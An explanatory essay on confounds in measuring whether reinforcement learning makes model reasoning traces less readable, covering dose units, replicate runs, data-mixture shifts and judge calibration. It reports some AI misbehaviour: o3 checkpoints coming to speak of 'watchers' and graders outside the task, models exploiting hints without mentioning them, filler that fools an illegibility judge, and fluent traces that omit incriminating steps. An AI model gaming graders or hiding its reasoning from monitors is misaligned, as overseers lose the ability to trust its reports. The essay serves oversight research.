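# Confounds in measuring whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning traces less readable

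## The claim to be tested and what can be mistaken for it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers a question. A trace may take two lines for a school arithmetic problem and tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) for an olympiad problem. People who oversee these models want to read the traces because a model that is about to cheat on a task may write down its plan first. Some recent models write traces that people find hard to follow, and several researchers suspect that the training methods are the cause.

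The claim concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a question many times, a program scores the attempts, and a small update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Outcome-based RL scores only the final answer. Each parameter update is called a step. A run may have ten thousand steps, and engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. The starting model is the model before the first step, and a checkpoint's dose is the amount of RL it has received, measured in steps, sampled traces or compute.

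A researcher with a series of checkpoints can give each one the same questions and see whether the traces become harder to read as the amount of RL increases. But many things besides RL can change between an early checkpoint and a late one, or between one test and the next.

### Why the reward leaves the wording free

The best-known example of nearly pure outcome-based RL is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they applied RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had so far learned only to continue text from web pages and e-books. For each question their algorithm samples 16 outputs, gives each a reward r, and computes an advantage:

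A = (r − mean reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training then raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each correct output then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole output, including the trace, so correct outputs get the same advantage whether their traces are clear or garbled.

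A few weak constraints on the trace remained. DeepSeek gave a second reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags, regardless of what the reasoning said. It also applied a small penalty for departing from a reference copy of the model, but it replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the reference changed as the model did.

Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove this intuition in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. The expected reward is the probability of the right answer, summed over every trace that might lead to it, regardless of what those traces look like. A run can therefore keep raising its reward while its language moves arbitrarily far from human language. Under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of texts, that distance has a finite upper limit.

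The theorem shows that drift can happen under RL. Sullivan and Koller state that RL does not in itself cause drift, and they cite evidence that it tends to settle on solutions close to the starting model. Their measure of drift, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is also broader than readability. It grows as the model gives less probability to things that people would write. A model that always used one stock phrasing in perfect English would therefore score as having a very large drift, because it would give almost no probability to other phrasings.

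### What raised the question

Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero had poor readability and occasionally combined English and Chinese within one response. The main text gives no readability score. Their explanation for the mixing concerns data as much as RL. The base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text, which "might be the cause" of the mixing when no reward discouraged it. While training R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek-R1, which they built partly to fix these problems, they saw mixing particularly when the training questions came in several languages.

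ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, found "little to no evidence of incoherence" when it ran R1-Zero on those puzzles, though it acknowledged that other users had confirmed DeepSeek's account of the model's poor readability. R1-Zero's readability seems to depend on what it is asked.

The other thing that prompted the claim was o3, one of a series of models that OpenAI trained by RL to write a long chain of thought before answering. Published samples of its traces contain strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) add that some of o3's terms changed meaning during RL.

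### Four claims

Discussion of these cases often runs together four claims that need quite different evidence.

- The existence claim: some models write traces that people cannot follow.
- The comparison claim: RL-trained models write less readable traces than their starting models.
- The dose-response claim: readability changes systematically, in this case downwards, because the dose of RL rises.
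- The extrapolation claim: readability will go on falling as developers apply more RL than they have so far.

A few genuine samples establish the existence claim, but estimating how common such traces are requires a random sample. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, ran 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found that every reasoning model outside Anthropic's Claude family sometimes wrote illegible text. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reported much more favorable results for five models, including DeepSeek-R1. Average legibility was at least 97% of the maximum, and no trace fell in the bottom two of five grades. They scored only traces that ended in a correct answer, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Readers can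 also mistake the cause of illegibility in a genuine sample. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a blog post, reports that R1 from a different hosting company produced no trace above 5 on the illegibility scale Jose used, whereas Jose had found 29.4% above 7.

Testing the comparison claim requires the actual starting model, given the same questions under the same conditions. Jose infers that RL probably causes illegibility because DeepSeek-V3, which he calls the base model of R1 and R1-Zero, almost never writes illegible text. However, Guo and colleagues trained both models from DeepSeek-V3-Base and use the name DeepSeek-V3 for an instructed model that had its own fine-tuning and RL. If Jose means the same model, V3 and R1-Zero share a base model, and V3's clean traces may be partly due to its own later training. Using the true starting model creates a different problem. The three small base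 models that Sullivan and Koller tested kept going after they answered, inventing further questions and answers. A reader might well rate such text as less readable, and RL would then appear to improve readability just by teaching the model to stop.

Testing the dose-response claim requires several checkpoints from the same run, and preferably several runs, because two checkpoints can't distinguish a gradual decline from a single jump. At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's 10,400, for example, DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. Any change in readability across that step could reflect the new limit as well as the extra RL.

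The extrapolation claim needs the strongest evidence, either a trend that holds over a wide range of doses and in more than one model, or a mechanism that guarantees the trend will continue. Sullivan and Koller offer something like a mechanism. They prove that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward, and they conclude that advancing the frontier by RL means accepting more and more drift. The proof relies on an ideal model that puts all its probability on the single most likely answer, and approaching that ideal increases the divergence even if the traces do not change. Sullivan and Koller concede this, but reply that on problems people cannot solve, a humanlike but mistaken trace followed by a correct answer would mean that the words in the trace had changed their meaning. That may be right, but it does not apply to the many tasks on which people reason correctly,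 and they leave open how steep the trade-off is in practice, so the theorem cannot be used to predict readability.

### Readability, faithfulness and monitorability

All four claims concern readability, which many sources call legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that earlier work defines the word inconsistently. Emmons and colleagues ask whether a human can read and follow the reasoning, even if it is confused or wrong. They also require it to be in the user's language, so a flawless Chinese trace for an English question scores zero. Sullivan and Koller cut each trace off at ten points, withhold the question, and have three small language models guess the final answer from the partial trace. Their test rewards traces that state the answer early and penalizes clear ones that reach it only in the last line. The two measures could therefore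 move in opposite directions over the same run.

Readability is different from faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. *TRACE* (2026) summarises three experimental findings about faithfulness, none of which requires the trace to be unreadable. Written explanations can misrepresent what drove an answer, answers can stay the same when the trace is corrupted, and RL-trained models that exploit a hint mention it only in a minority of cases.

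Monitorability is whether a monitor, human or machine, can use the trace to detect misbehaviour, so it depends on who is reading. A fluent trace that leaves out the incriminating step defeats a monitor, but an oddly worded trace may still be usable. For example, o3 used "watchers" for human overseers, and Jose notes that a monitor aware of this could flag an otherwise baffling passage for review.

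Whether unreadable text helps the model reach its answer is a separate question. Jose cut the traces of QwQ, an open reasoning model, at the point where they turned illegible and forced an immediate answer, and wrong answers rose by 36%. As a commenter pointed out, the cut also removed any sensible reasoning that came later. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much the trace causally affects the answer and whether an outside verifier can reach the same answer from it. Both measures improved during RL when supervised training on a small set of good traces came first. This is not direct evidence about readability, but it is a reason not to assume that more RL worsens every desirable property of a trace.

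### How a confounder imitates drift, and how it hides it

A confounder is something that varies with the dose and also affects the readability score, so that researchers mistake its effect for that of RL. A mediator is something that RL itself changes and that in turn changes readability, so that it carries part of RL's effect. Five causal chains cover most of the cases, with an arrow meaning "affects":

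- dose → wording of the trace → score
- dose → trace length → score
- training schedule → dose, and also training schedule → data mixture → wording → score
- serving setup → wording → score
- judge → score

Trace length is a mediator, because traces often grow during RL and longer traces may be harder to follow. The data mixture, meaning the proportions of task types, difficulties and languages, is a confounder whenever the schedule changes it during the run, because later checkpoints have then had both more RL and different questions. The serving setup is the software, numerical precision, sampling settings and length limits used to run the model, and the judge is the person or program that assigns the score, often another language model. Neither depends on the amount of RL, but they become confounders when researchers generate or score early traces differently from late ones.

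If the questions get harder during a training run, the average illegibility score can rise even though the model's writing on questions of the same difficulty hasn't changed. Suppose that at every checkpoint a judge rates the model's traces 2 for illegibility on easy questions and 5 on hard ones, and a team takes its traces from the training logs. Early on, 80% of the questions are easy and the average is 2.6. By the end, only 20% are easy and the average is 4.4. The graph shows a marked decline in readability, but the change in question difficulty caused all of it. Splitting the scores by difficulty would expose the error, since both lines would be flat. The example is fairly realistic, as Jose found that reasoning models were more often illegible on harder questions.

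In a second imaginary run, RL does make the traces less readable, and the illegibility score would rise from 2 to 4 if both checkpoints were sampled the same way. But the team samples the early checkpoint at temperature 1.0, which makes word choice fairly random and adds 2 points to the score. It samples the late checkpoint at 0.6, which adds none. Both checkpoints score 4, so the team reports no drift. It would need to resample the early checkpoint at 0.6 to find the mistake. Temperature can matter this much in practice. Guo and colleagues lowered it to 0.7 for the second RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 because higher values produced incoherent text.

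### What an ideal experiment would hold fixed

The ideal experiment compares copies of one starting model that differ only in how much outcome-based RL they have received. Training uses the same mixture of questions and the same length limit throughout, and never rewards the language or brevity of the trace. Every checkpoint then answers the same test questions with the same prompt and serving setup, and the same judge scores the traces without being told which checkpoint produced them. Repeating the whole procedure with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, shows how much the result varies by chance.

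Sullivan and Koller come close to this standard for a different comparison, RL against supervised fine-tuning. They trained three small base models with each method on the same set of school mathematics problems, using five seeds for each model and method. They chose base models so that earlier fine-tuning on unknown data would not affect the result. Because the two methods ended at different accuracies, they also compared checkpoints matched as closely as possible on accuracy. On these checkpoints, the RL traces were less legible than those from supervised fine-tuning for Llama and Gemma (differences of −0.28 and −0.18 in the area under their legibility curve) and about equally legible for Qwen (0.01).

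The experiment varies the training method but does not test the dose-response claim. The fine-tuned models had worked examples to imitate, so the gap could exist because imitation made their traces clearer, even if RL did not reduce readability. Scoring the starting models and several checkpoints from each RL run would distinguish a gain from imitation from a loss under RL.

Matching on accuracy is more doubtful in a study of how the amount of RL affects readability. RL normally raises accuracy and often lengthens traces, so a researcher who picks late checkpoints or traces to match early ones on accuracy or length may discard part of the effect under study.

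## Choosing the dose, the control run and the number of runs

RL changes both accuracy and trace length, so they are poor ways to line up checkpoints, and a researcher needs another measure of how much RL each checkpoint has had. Most people use steps, since training software numbers checkpoints that way. This works well within one run at fixed settings, where the checkpoint at step 400 has had twice as much training as the one at step 200. Step counts can mislead when comparing runs, because engineers may choose a different number of questions and traces per step for each run.

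### Units of dose

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a January 2026 post from SPAR, a research mentoring programme in AI safety, describes runs that typically used 128 questions per step and sampled 5 traces for each question. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, a post about rewarding a model for unreadable reasoning, used 64 questions per step with 16 traces each. Over 500 steps, the SPAR setup produces 500 × 128 × 5 = 320,000 traces and the other produces 500 × 64 × 16 = 512,000, but the SPAR setup uses twice as many questions.

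Runs with different step counts can also have the same dose. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports 20 steps of 256 questions with 16 traces each, and *PRIOR* (2026), a paper on tool use in models that read images, reports 32 steps of 512 questions with 5 traces each. Both come to 81,920 traces. A step can also include more than one update to the weights, and some of the experiments in *The Path Not Taken* (2025) made four per step.

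Other parts of the recipe matter too. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted how often models write "wait" in their traces. They trained the base model of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, for 400 steps with their own RL recipe, and compared the result with the institute's released run from the same base. Relative to the base model, the frequency of "wait" rose to 1.58 times in the released run and fell to 0.81 times in theirs. This shows that two runs can change a model's wording in opposite directions over the same number of steps, though it isn't direct evidence about readability, because "wait" is a readable word.

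Sampled traces are a better unit for comparing recipes, though they ignore length. The run that rewarded unreadable reasoning produced about 4 million traces and 1 billion tokens, or roughly 250 tokens per trace. A run with 10,000-token traces would reach 1 billion tokens after 100,000 traces. Counting tokens accounts for this difference, as does measuring compute, which grows with the number of tokens for a given model. But both depend on trace length, which RL changes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Olmo models, shows responses growing longer during RL and then levelling off. When a run's traces lengthen like this, its token count rises faster than that of a run whose traces stay short, even if both have had the same number of updates.

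Many sampled traces also contribute nothing to the update, so counting them does not measure how much training signal the model received. If all the traces for a question earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero. Sullivan and Koller suggest that this is why their Gemma models drifted less than their Llama models. The task was so hard for Gemma that it received little training signal, and its weights could not move far.

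The reward a model has reached is an unreliable measure of training progress because it also depends on how hard the questions are and what the starting model could already do. Sullivan and Koller's Qwen model went from 20% to 79% accuracy, and they attribute about two-thirds of the gain to its learning to stop writing after it had answered. Reward can also fall as training continues, as it did in some long SPAR runs that penalized the model for missing a length target, so a graph with reward on the horizontal axis would place some later points in those runs before earlier ones.

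Divergence from the starting model, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' outputs, is a circular choice of dose because it already measures how far the outputs have drifted. Suppose two copies of a model receive the same RL, but one happens to start mixing languages. That copy will have higher divergence and lower readability, so a plot of readability against divergence would wrongly suggest that more RL makes traces less readable. Divergence is still useful for checking that training changed the model at all. If it stays near zero, stable readability is little evidence of what a larger dose would do.

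It is safest to measure the dose of training in a unit the experimenter sets in advance. This means training steps for comparisons within a run and the number of sampled traces for comparisons between runs, with tokens and compute also reported.

### The SPAR experiments and their control

The SPAR team trained two small models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its 7B counterpart, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek had made both by fine-tuning Qwen models on traces from R1, so even the starting models had learned their style from an RL-trained model. To save compute, the team used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They trained with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and R1. Most runs used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and others used Big-Math, a larger collection that includes olympiad problems.

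They varied three settings:

- the sampling temperature during training, from 0.9 to 1.5;
- the KL coefficient, with values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and their negatives, where a positive value penalizes divergence from the starting model and a negative one rewards it;
- the length budget, a target number of tokens, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus, usually, 0.002 for every token by which the response missed the target.

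Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, scored readability from 0 to 100, with 100 the most readable. The prompt covered English text, grammar, word choice, ease of understanding and suitable verbosity, so length could affect the score directly.

High temperature had the clearest effect. In several GSM8K runs at temperature 1.5 with a small bonus for unpredictable output, the model wrote more and more nonsense tokens as training went on, while accuracy rose or held steady. Fragments of code and foreign words appeared mid-sentence, but the steps needed for the answer remained in plain English. Removing the bonus or lowering the temperature to 1.3 resulted in little or no nonsense.

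Rewarding divergence often led models to solve the problem normally and then add hundreds of meaningless tokens, an easy way to diverge and still earn the reward for a correct answer. With a coefficient of −0.05 and a training temperature of 0.3, however, the models' reasoning often stayed fully readable after two passes through GSM8K.

The length budgets did not produce the compressed, unreadable reasoning the team hoped to study. One model had a budget of 50 tokens on every problem, and after about 30,000 examples it had mostly stopped doing useful work in its traces and was filling them to exactly 50 tokens. In another run, the team gradually lowered the budget. Responses shrank to about 180 tokens and were generally readable, but accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%. A commenter on the post, who had used a different model and task, reported that forcing the model to write more than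 it otherwise would had produced strange language, but the commenter had since deleted the logs.

The comparison closest to a controlled test used the 1.5B model and about 64,000 Big-Math problems, or 500 steps at the usual batch size. One copy trained at temperature 1.5, with no bonus for unpredictability, and the control trained at temperature 1. The team then sampled both at temperature 1 to keep the noise from a higher sampling temperature out of the judge's scores. The copy trained at 1.5 eventually produced some nonsense even at this lower temperature, but still answered correctly.

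If the two runs were otherwise identical, the training temperature probably caused the nonsense. Comparing them doesn't measure the effect of RL, because both copies had the same amount of it. To measure that effect, the team would need to compare the control's checkpoints with the starting model, and ideally also train a copy for the same number of updates without an outcome reward, for example by supervised fine-tuning.

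On questions the models got wrong, the control's traces were also unexpectedly less readable than those of the model trained at temperature 1.5, and the team was unsure why. They suggest that the high-temperature model first learned to concentrate its probability on fewer words, which made its writing cleaner at temperature 1, and only later came to tolerate nonsense. The difference could also come from selection, because the two models may fail on different questions. If the control fails mainly on the hardest ones, its wrong answers will tend to come with messier traces. With only one model of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance.

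The SPAR team call high-temperature training somewhat unrealistic and note that it degrades the final response as well as the trace. They were trying to produce unreadable reasoning to study, so their runs do not show how often it arises in ordinary training. At lower temperatures they usually saw few abnormal outputs, which is mild evidence against a large effect in models of this size.

### Many checkpoints from one run

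Each checkpoint in a training run is the previous one plus a few more updates, so a steady decline in readability across 20 checkpoints is weaker evidence than it looks. If an odd phrase happens to appear in several correct traces early on, training will reinforce it and every later checkpoint may inherit it, though a second run might never produce it.

A checkpoint adds little new information if researchers can predict it from earlier ones, and two papers show that they sometimes can. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that weights and outputs change almost linearly with training, with an R² above 0.7. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) describes a method that extrapolates later checkpoints from the early part of a run. The extrapolated checkpoints match or exceed the real ones on a mathematics test.

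A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n(1 − r) / (1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints' chance departures from the recipe's average trend across runs. The formula assumes that this correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further checkpoint. With n = 20 and r = 0.9, it gives 20 × 0.1 / 1.9 = 1.05, or about one observation. The formula is an approximation for long series, and the exact sum for 20 checkpoints gives 1.8. Saving checkpoints ten times as often doesn't help, because neighbours among the 200 checkpoints would correlate at about 0.99 and the effective number would still be about one.

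Adding test questions does not reduce the variation between runs. Suppose the true readability of the final checkpoint varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points out of 100, and individual traces within a run vary with a standard deviation of 20. Scoring 500 traces from one run gives a sampling error of 0.9 points, and scoring 5,000 reduces it to 0.3, but the standard deviation between runs is still 4 points.

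In the released Olmo run that started from the base model, Kou and colleagues found that "wait" rose from 4.9 to 12.4 occurrences per thousand tokens, a statistically significant trend (p < 0.001). They warn that each released series is a single training run, so their intervals cover only the randomness of sampling traces from it. They also sampled the final checkpoint with six different seeds and got a mean of 12.68 with a standard deviation of 1.55. Because all six samples came from the same training run, they can't be used to estimate how a second run would turn out.

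### How many runs

Replicates are runs that differ only in seed, but what the seed changes depends on the software. In *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that operate graphical interfaces, the seed determined which 8,000 training questions were used, their order and the sampling of traces during training. Differences between these replicates therefore include variation from the choice of questions. All the runs started from the same checkpoint, so they could not show how the recipe would affect a different starting model.

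Suppose a team measures how much readability changes from the starting model in each of several runs. The table gives the 95% interval around the average change, then the smallest true change that an ordinary t-test would detect 80% of the time. Both are in units of the standard deviation between runs. They assume roughly normal variation and enough traces to make sampling error negligible.

| Runs | 95% interval | Smallest change detected 80% of the time |
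|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 5 | ± 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | ± 0.7 | 1.0 |

With a standard deviation of 4 points, three runs give a confidence interval of about ±10 points and could reliably detect only a change of 13 points or more. Five runs could reliably detect a change of about 7 points.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% interval for the true value runs from about half to six times the estimate. In *PRIOR*, two groups of three runs used the same RL recipe but started from different fine-tuned models. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.19 points in one group and 1.08 in the other. If the true standard deviations were equal, the estimates would differ by at least this ratio about 6% of the time.

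The published spread between runs varies widely from one task to another. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports standard deviations of 5 to 12 percentage points across three GRPO runs, depending on the test. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7B models trained to write code and less than 0.5 for 32B models. These figures are for accuracy, and readability may be more or less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs that differed only in seed spanned 7.7 points in accuracy, but their traces were all entirely in Greek and similar in length. A readability study therefore has to measure how much the readability score itself varies between runs.

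Pairing runs by seed can make a comparison of two recipes more precise when there are only a few runs. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with a modified version on competition mathematics, using the same three seeds for each. Ordinary GRPO solved 43.3%, 47.8% and 44.4% of problems within 256 attempts, and the modified version solved 46.7%, 52.2% and 46.7%. If all six runs are treated as unrelated, the average advantage of 3.4 points has a 95% interval of about ±6.3. Comparing runs with the same seed narrows the interval to ±2.6, which excludes zero. It narrows because both methods scored highest with the same seed, so part of the variation between runs cancels out. Three pairs are still very few, but pairing by seed would also strengthen the SPAR team's comparison of training temperatures.

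Replicates may also drift in different ways. Sullivan and Koller asked models trained with one seed to guess answers from the partial traces of models trained with another. The RL-trained Llama and Gemma models did worse at this than their fine-tuned counterparts, and Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run had developed its own way of writing. That inference is somewhat weak because the gap was even larger for outside readers, so the traces may simply have been harder for anyone to follow. The SPAR team also found that some odd tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", recurred across seeds. Until it is clear whether runs drift differently, testing one run with a list of strange words built from another is risky, since the list might miss new kinds of drift.

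### Positive controls and findings of no drift

A study may find no decline in readability because its judge can't detect one. Researchers can guard against this with a positive control, which is a run or set of texts they know to be hard to read. They put it through the same pipeline as the real checkpoints.

*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* reports training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems for up to 4,000 steps, with rewards for both correct answers and reasoning that did not look like ordinary mathematics or English. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated illegibility from 0 to 1. The system prompt also told Qwen that its reasoning could be weird and that humans would not see it.

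In one run, the model learned to write a long stretch of nonsense and then solve the problem normally, which fooled a weak version of the rating prompt. With a stricter prompt, another model wrote nearly the same useless filler for every problem. A third model, with a weaker incentive to be illegible, wrote ordinary mathematics and then repeated its last line until it ran out of space, which partly fooled the weak prompt. A study's judge should rate the filler as unreadable. The trace with the repeated last line tests whether the judge wrongly rates clear reasoning as unreadable.

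None of these models learned reasoning that was both unreadable and useful, even when directly rewarded for illegibility. The author warns against drawing strong conclusions from this because the model was small and tuning was limited.

Extreme examples of unreadable traces show only that a judge can recognize gibberish. A real decline may be much milder, so a study also needs graded controls. Researchers could take clear traces from the starting model, garble a sentence in 5%, 10% or 20% of them, and find the smallest share that detectably changes the average score. This tests whether the judge is sensitive enough and the sample of traces large enough, but variation between training runs also limits what the study can detect.

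Researchers who report no drift should also report the smallest change their study could have detected. Suppose three runs show an average change of −2 points, with an interval from −12 to +8. This is not statistically significant, but it is compatible with a 12-point decline. If the researchers had decided beforehand that a 5-point decline would matter to a human reader, they could rule out a meaningful decline only if the whole interval lay above −5.

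### Open checkpoint series

Few outsiders can run these tests on commercial models. *BODHI* (2026), a study of diversity in model reasoning, notes that popular vendors do not release intermediate checkpoints from post-training, the stage that includes RL. The Olmo 3 family is the main exception. Kou and colleagues used three of its RL series, all available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence:

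| Series | Starting model | RL steps they used |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math | base model | 100, 200, 400, 700, 1,000, 1,400, 1,900, final |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | fine-tuned and preference-tuned model | 25, 100, 250, 500, 750, 1,000, 1,375 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Think | fine-tuned and preference-tuned model | 100, 300, 700, 1,200, 1,800, 2,300 |

The starting models are also public, as are checkpoints from the supervised fine-tuning that preceded RL for the 7B Think model. RL-Zero-Math is the best suited to testing outcome-based RL, because the 7B Think run also rewarded instruction following and general response quality, which could affect how the model writes. However, the step number of the final RL-Zero-Math model is undocumented, and Kou and colleagues leave that model off their step axis.

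The related Olmo runs are not replicates. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists four RL-Zero models, each trained on different questions (mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mixture), and two later versions trained for more steps. *Olmo 3* says that version 3.1 also raised the maximum response length from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens and corrected the loss calculation, so comparing the earlier and later mathematics models does not isolate the effect of dose.

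*BODHI* trained most of the models it studied and released the intermediate checkpoints. Its matched sequences take Qwen3-8B-Base and a 12B Gemma model through fine-tuning on worked solutions and then RL on mathematics problems. These sequences were designed to compare a model before and after RL, so they suit the comparison claim better than the dose-response claim.

A researcher could use these series to test whether readability fell in a particular run, but replication would require new training. Sullivan and Koller have released the code for their small runs. Rerunning the 15 that used RL and saving checkpoints at fixed intervals would give five replicates for each of three starting models, although those models write at most 256 tokens per answer.

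## Separating reinforcement learning from changes in data and training stage

RL is seldom the only thing that changes a model between the first and last checkpoints of a run. Engineers change the training questions as the model improves, and they add other kinds of training before, between and after the RL stages. These changes tend to correlate with the step count, so a plot of readability against steps mixes their effects with those of RL.

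### How the questions change during a run

The most deliberate change is a curriculum, in which engineers start with easy questions and move on to harder ones. A similar shift happens without much planning when the training software drops questions the model already solves, which saves compute because those questions no longer contribute to the update. The remaining questions are ones the model still gets wrong, and on average they get harder as training goes on.

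Engineers also add new kinds of task partway through training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a second RL stage of 1,700 steps in which general instruction data and rewards based on human preferences were added only for the last 400. Checkpoints from steps 1,200 and 1,700 would therefore differ in the questions and rewards used to train them, as well as in the amount of RL. Adding a language could matter just as much, since DeepSeek saw more language mixing when the training questions came in several languages. Raising the length limit, as DeepSeek did late in R1-Zero's run, lets the model write traces that the old limit would have cut off.

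Suppose a model's traces have an illegibility score of 2 on easy questions and 4 on hard ones at every checkpoint. Moving from 80% easy questions to 40% raises the average from 2.4 to 3.2, although the model has not changed. A researcher who knows the scores for each type of question can split the change in the average into two parts:

change in average = Σ (late share − early share) × early score + Σ late share × (late score − early score)

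The sums are over question types. The first part comes from the mixture and the second from the model. In the example, they are 0.8 and 0. If the traces had also become less legible by 0.5 on both types, the late average would be 3.7, with 0.8 of the rise due to the mixture and 0.5 to the model.

A changing mix of easy and hard questions can also hide a real decline in readability. If the share of easy questions rises from 40% to 80% during a run while the illegibility score rises by 0.8 on both easy and hard questions, the average stays at 3.2.

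Test difficulty has a similar effect on monitorability. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) planted hints in test questions and had a second model read the traces to detect the hints' influence. Their score multiplies the share of influenced traces the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced traces it clears. Scores fell as logic puzzles got larger and were lower on GPQA than on easier science questions.

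### Fixed test questions and their limits

Researchers can address this by scoring every checkpoint on the same held-out questions instead of scoring traces from the training log. They can then report a score for each combination of task type, difficulty and language, and average these scores with the same weights for every checkpoint. They should sort the questions by difficulty only once, for example by how often the starting model solves them. If they sorted them again at each checkpoint, the "hard" group would shrink to the questions that the latest checkpoint still fails, and its score could rise even if the model's writing stayed the same.

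Testing every checkpoint on the same questions does not remove the effect of changes in the training data. A later checkpoint trained on harder questions or a new language may write differently on the test questions too.

Xiong and colleagues tested this for monitorability. They used GRPO to train two small models that already wrote long traces, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, and rewarded only accuracy and format. Each run used a different set of training questions, but all runs lasted 800 steps and used the same tests. The table gives the average gains in monitorability for the two models on science, code and some general questions.

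| Training questions | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain, steps 300 to 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

With the same starting models and the same number of steps, a team that trained on mathematics would report that monitorability slipped after step 300, while a team that trained on everything would report that it kept rising. The early gains are probably somewhat overstated because they come from the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores is partly luck.

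Xiong and colleagues also changed the data in the middle of a run. They trained both models for 600 steps on everything except instruction following, then for another 600 on instruction following alone. Peak monitorability was 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the DeepSeek model, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 in runs that never included instruction following. On a plot against training steps, the improvement would look like a benefit of more RL. Part of it may be, because the runs with the switch lasted 1,200 steps and the others only 800. Training each model on the original data for all 1,200 steps would show how much of the improvement comes from longer training.

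The model scored lower after training on harder problems or with a longer response limit. After 400 steps on mathematics, the 1.5B model averaged 0.39 when trained on easy problems and 0.21 when trained on hard ones. With the problems held fixed, it averaged 0.36 under a limit of 4,096 tokens per response and 0.29 under a limit of 8,192. So moving to harder problems or raising the limit during training might lower the score even on fixed test questions. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model produced too few correct answers to the hard problems to learn from. If so, the model trained on them had in effect received less reinforcement learning, which is different from learning to write worse.

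All these results concern monitorability, and readability could respond differently. They are still a good reason to doubt that fixed test questions are enough.

Statistical adjustment helps little when the data mixture and the number of RL steps change together. If the share of hard questions climbs steadily from 20% to 60% over a run, attributing the whole trend to steps fits the data exactly as well as attributing it to hard questions. The experimenter has to vary the two separately, for example by copying the checkpoint just before the data changes, then training one copy on the old mixture and the other on the new one for the same number of steps. The difference between the two copies estimates the effect of the new data, and the first copy's change since the split estimates the effect of more RL on the old data. A team planning a run from scratch can avoid the problem by shuffling all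 the questions together at the start and keeping the length limit fixed.

### o3 before and after safety training

Training stages can also confound a comparison, and o3 is the most important case. Before releasing o3, OpenAI trained it with RL to improve its capabilities and then gave it safety training. o3's notorious garbled samples come from the released model, so either stage could have caused them.

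In their post on metagaming, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined checkpoints from part of the capabilities RL, before any safety training. They ran the checkpoints through test scenarios from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. In one, the model is under pressure to falsify a log to avoid a penalty.

The analysis of wording tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five scenarios. It measured how often each word appeared and whether it referred to something inside or outside the scenario's story. For example, "scoreboard" could refer to one in a game within the story or to one on which someone is grading the model. Early checkpoints rarely used these words. Later checkpoints used them more often, and more often to refer to things outside the story, such as whoever might be monitoring or grading the model.

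A change in meaning is harder to spot than a garbled sentence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these terms, whereas words like "disclaim" and "overshadows" stand out in degenerate text. "Redwood", as in the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also came to be used loosely in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. It appeared in these scenarios even more often than "OpenAI".

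The scenarios stayed the same and safety training had not begun, so neither can explain the change in these words. OpenAI also checked that longer traces did not account for the model's growing attention to oversight. The mixture of training tasks is still a possible confounder, since OpenAI has not made it public. If later training included more tasks with hidden tests, the model might have learned to write about graders because of those tasks, regardless of how much reinforcement learning it had received overall. The evidence also comes from a single training run.

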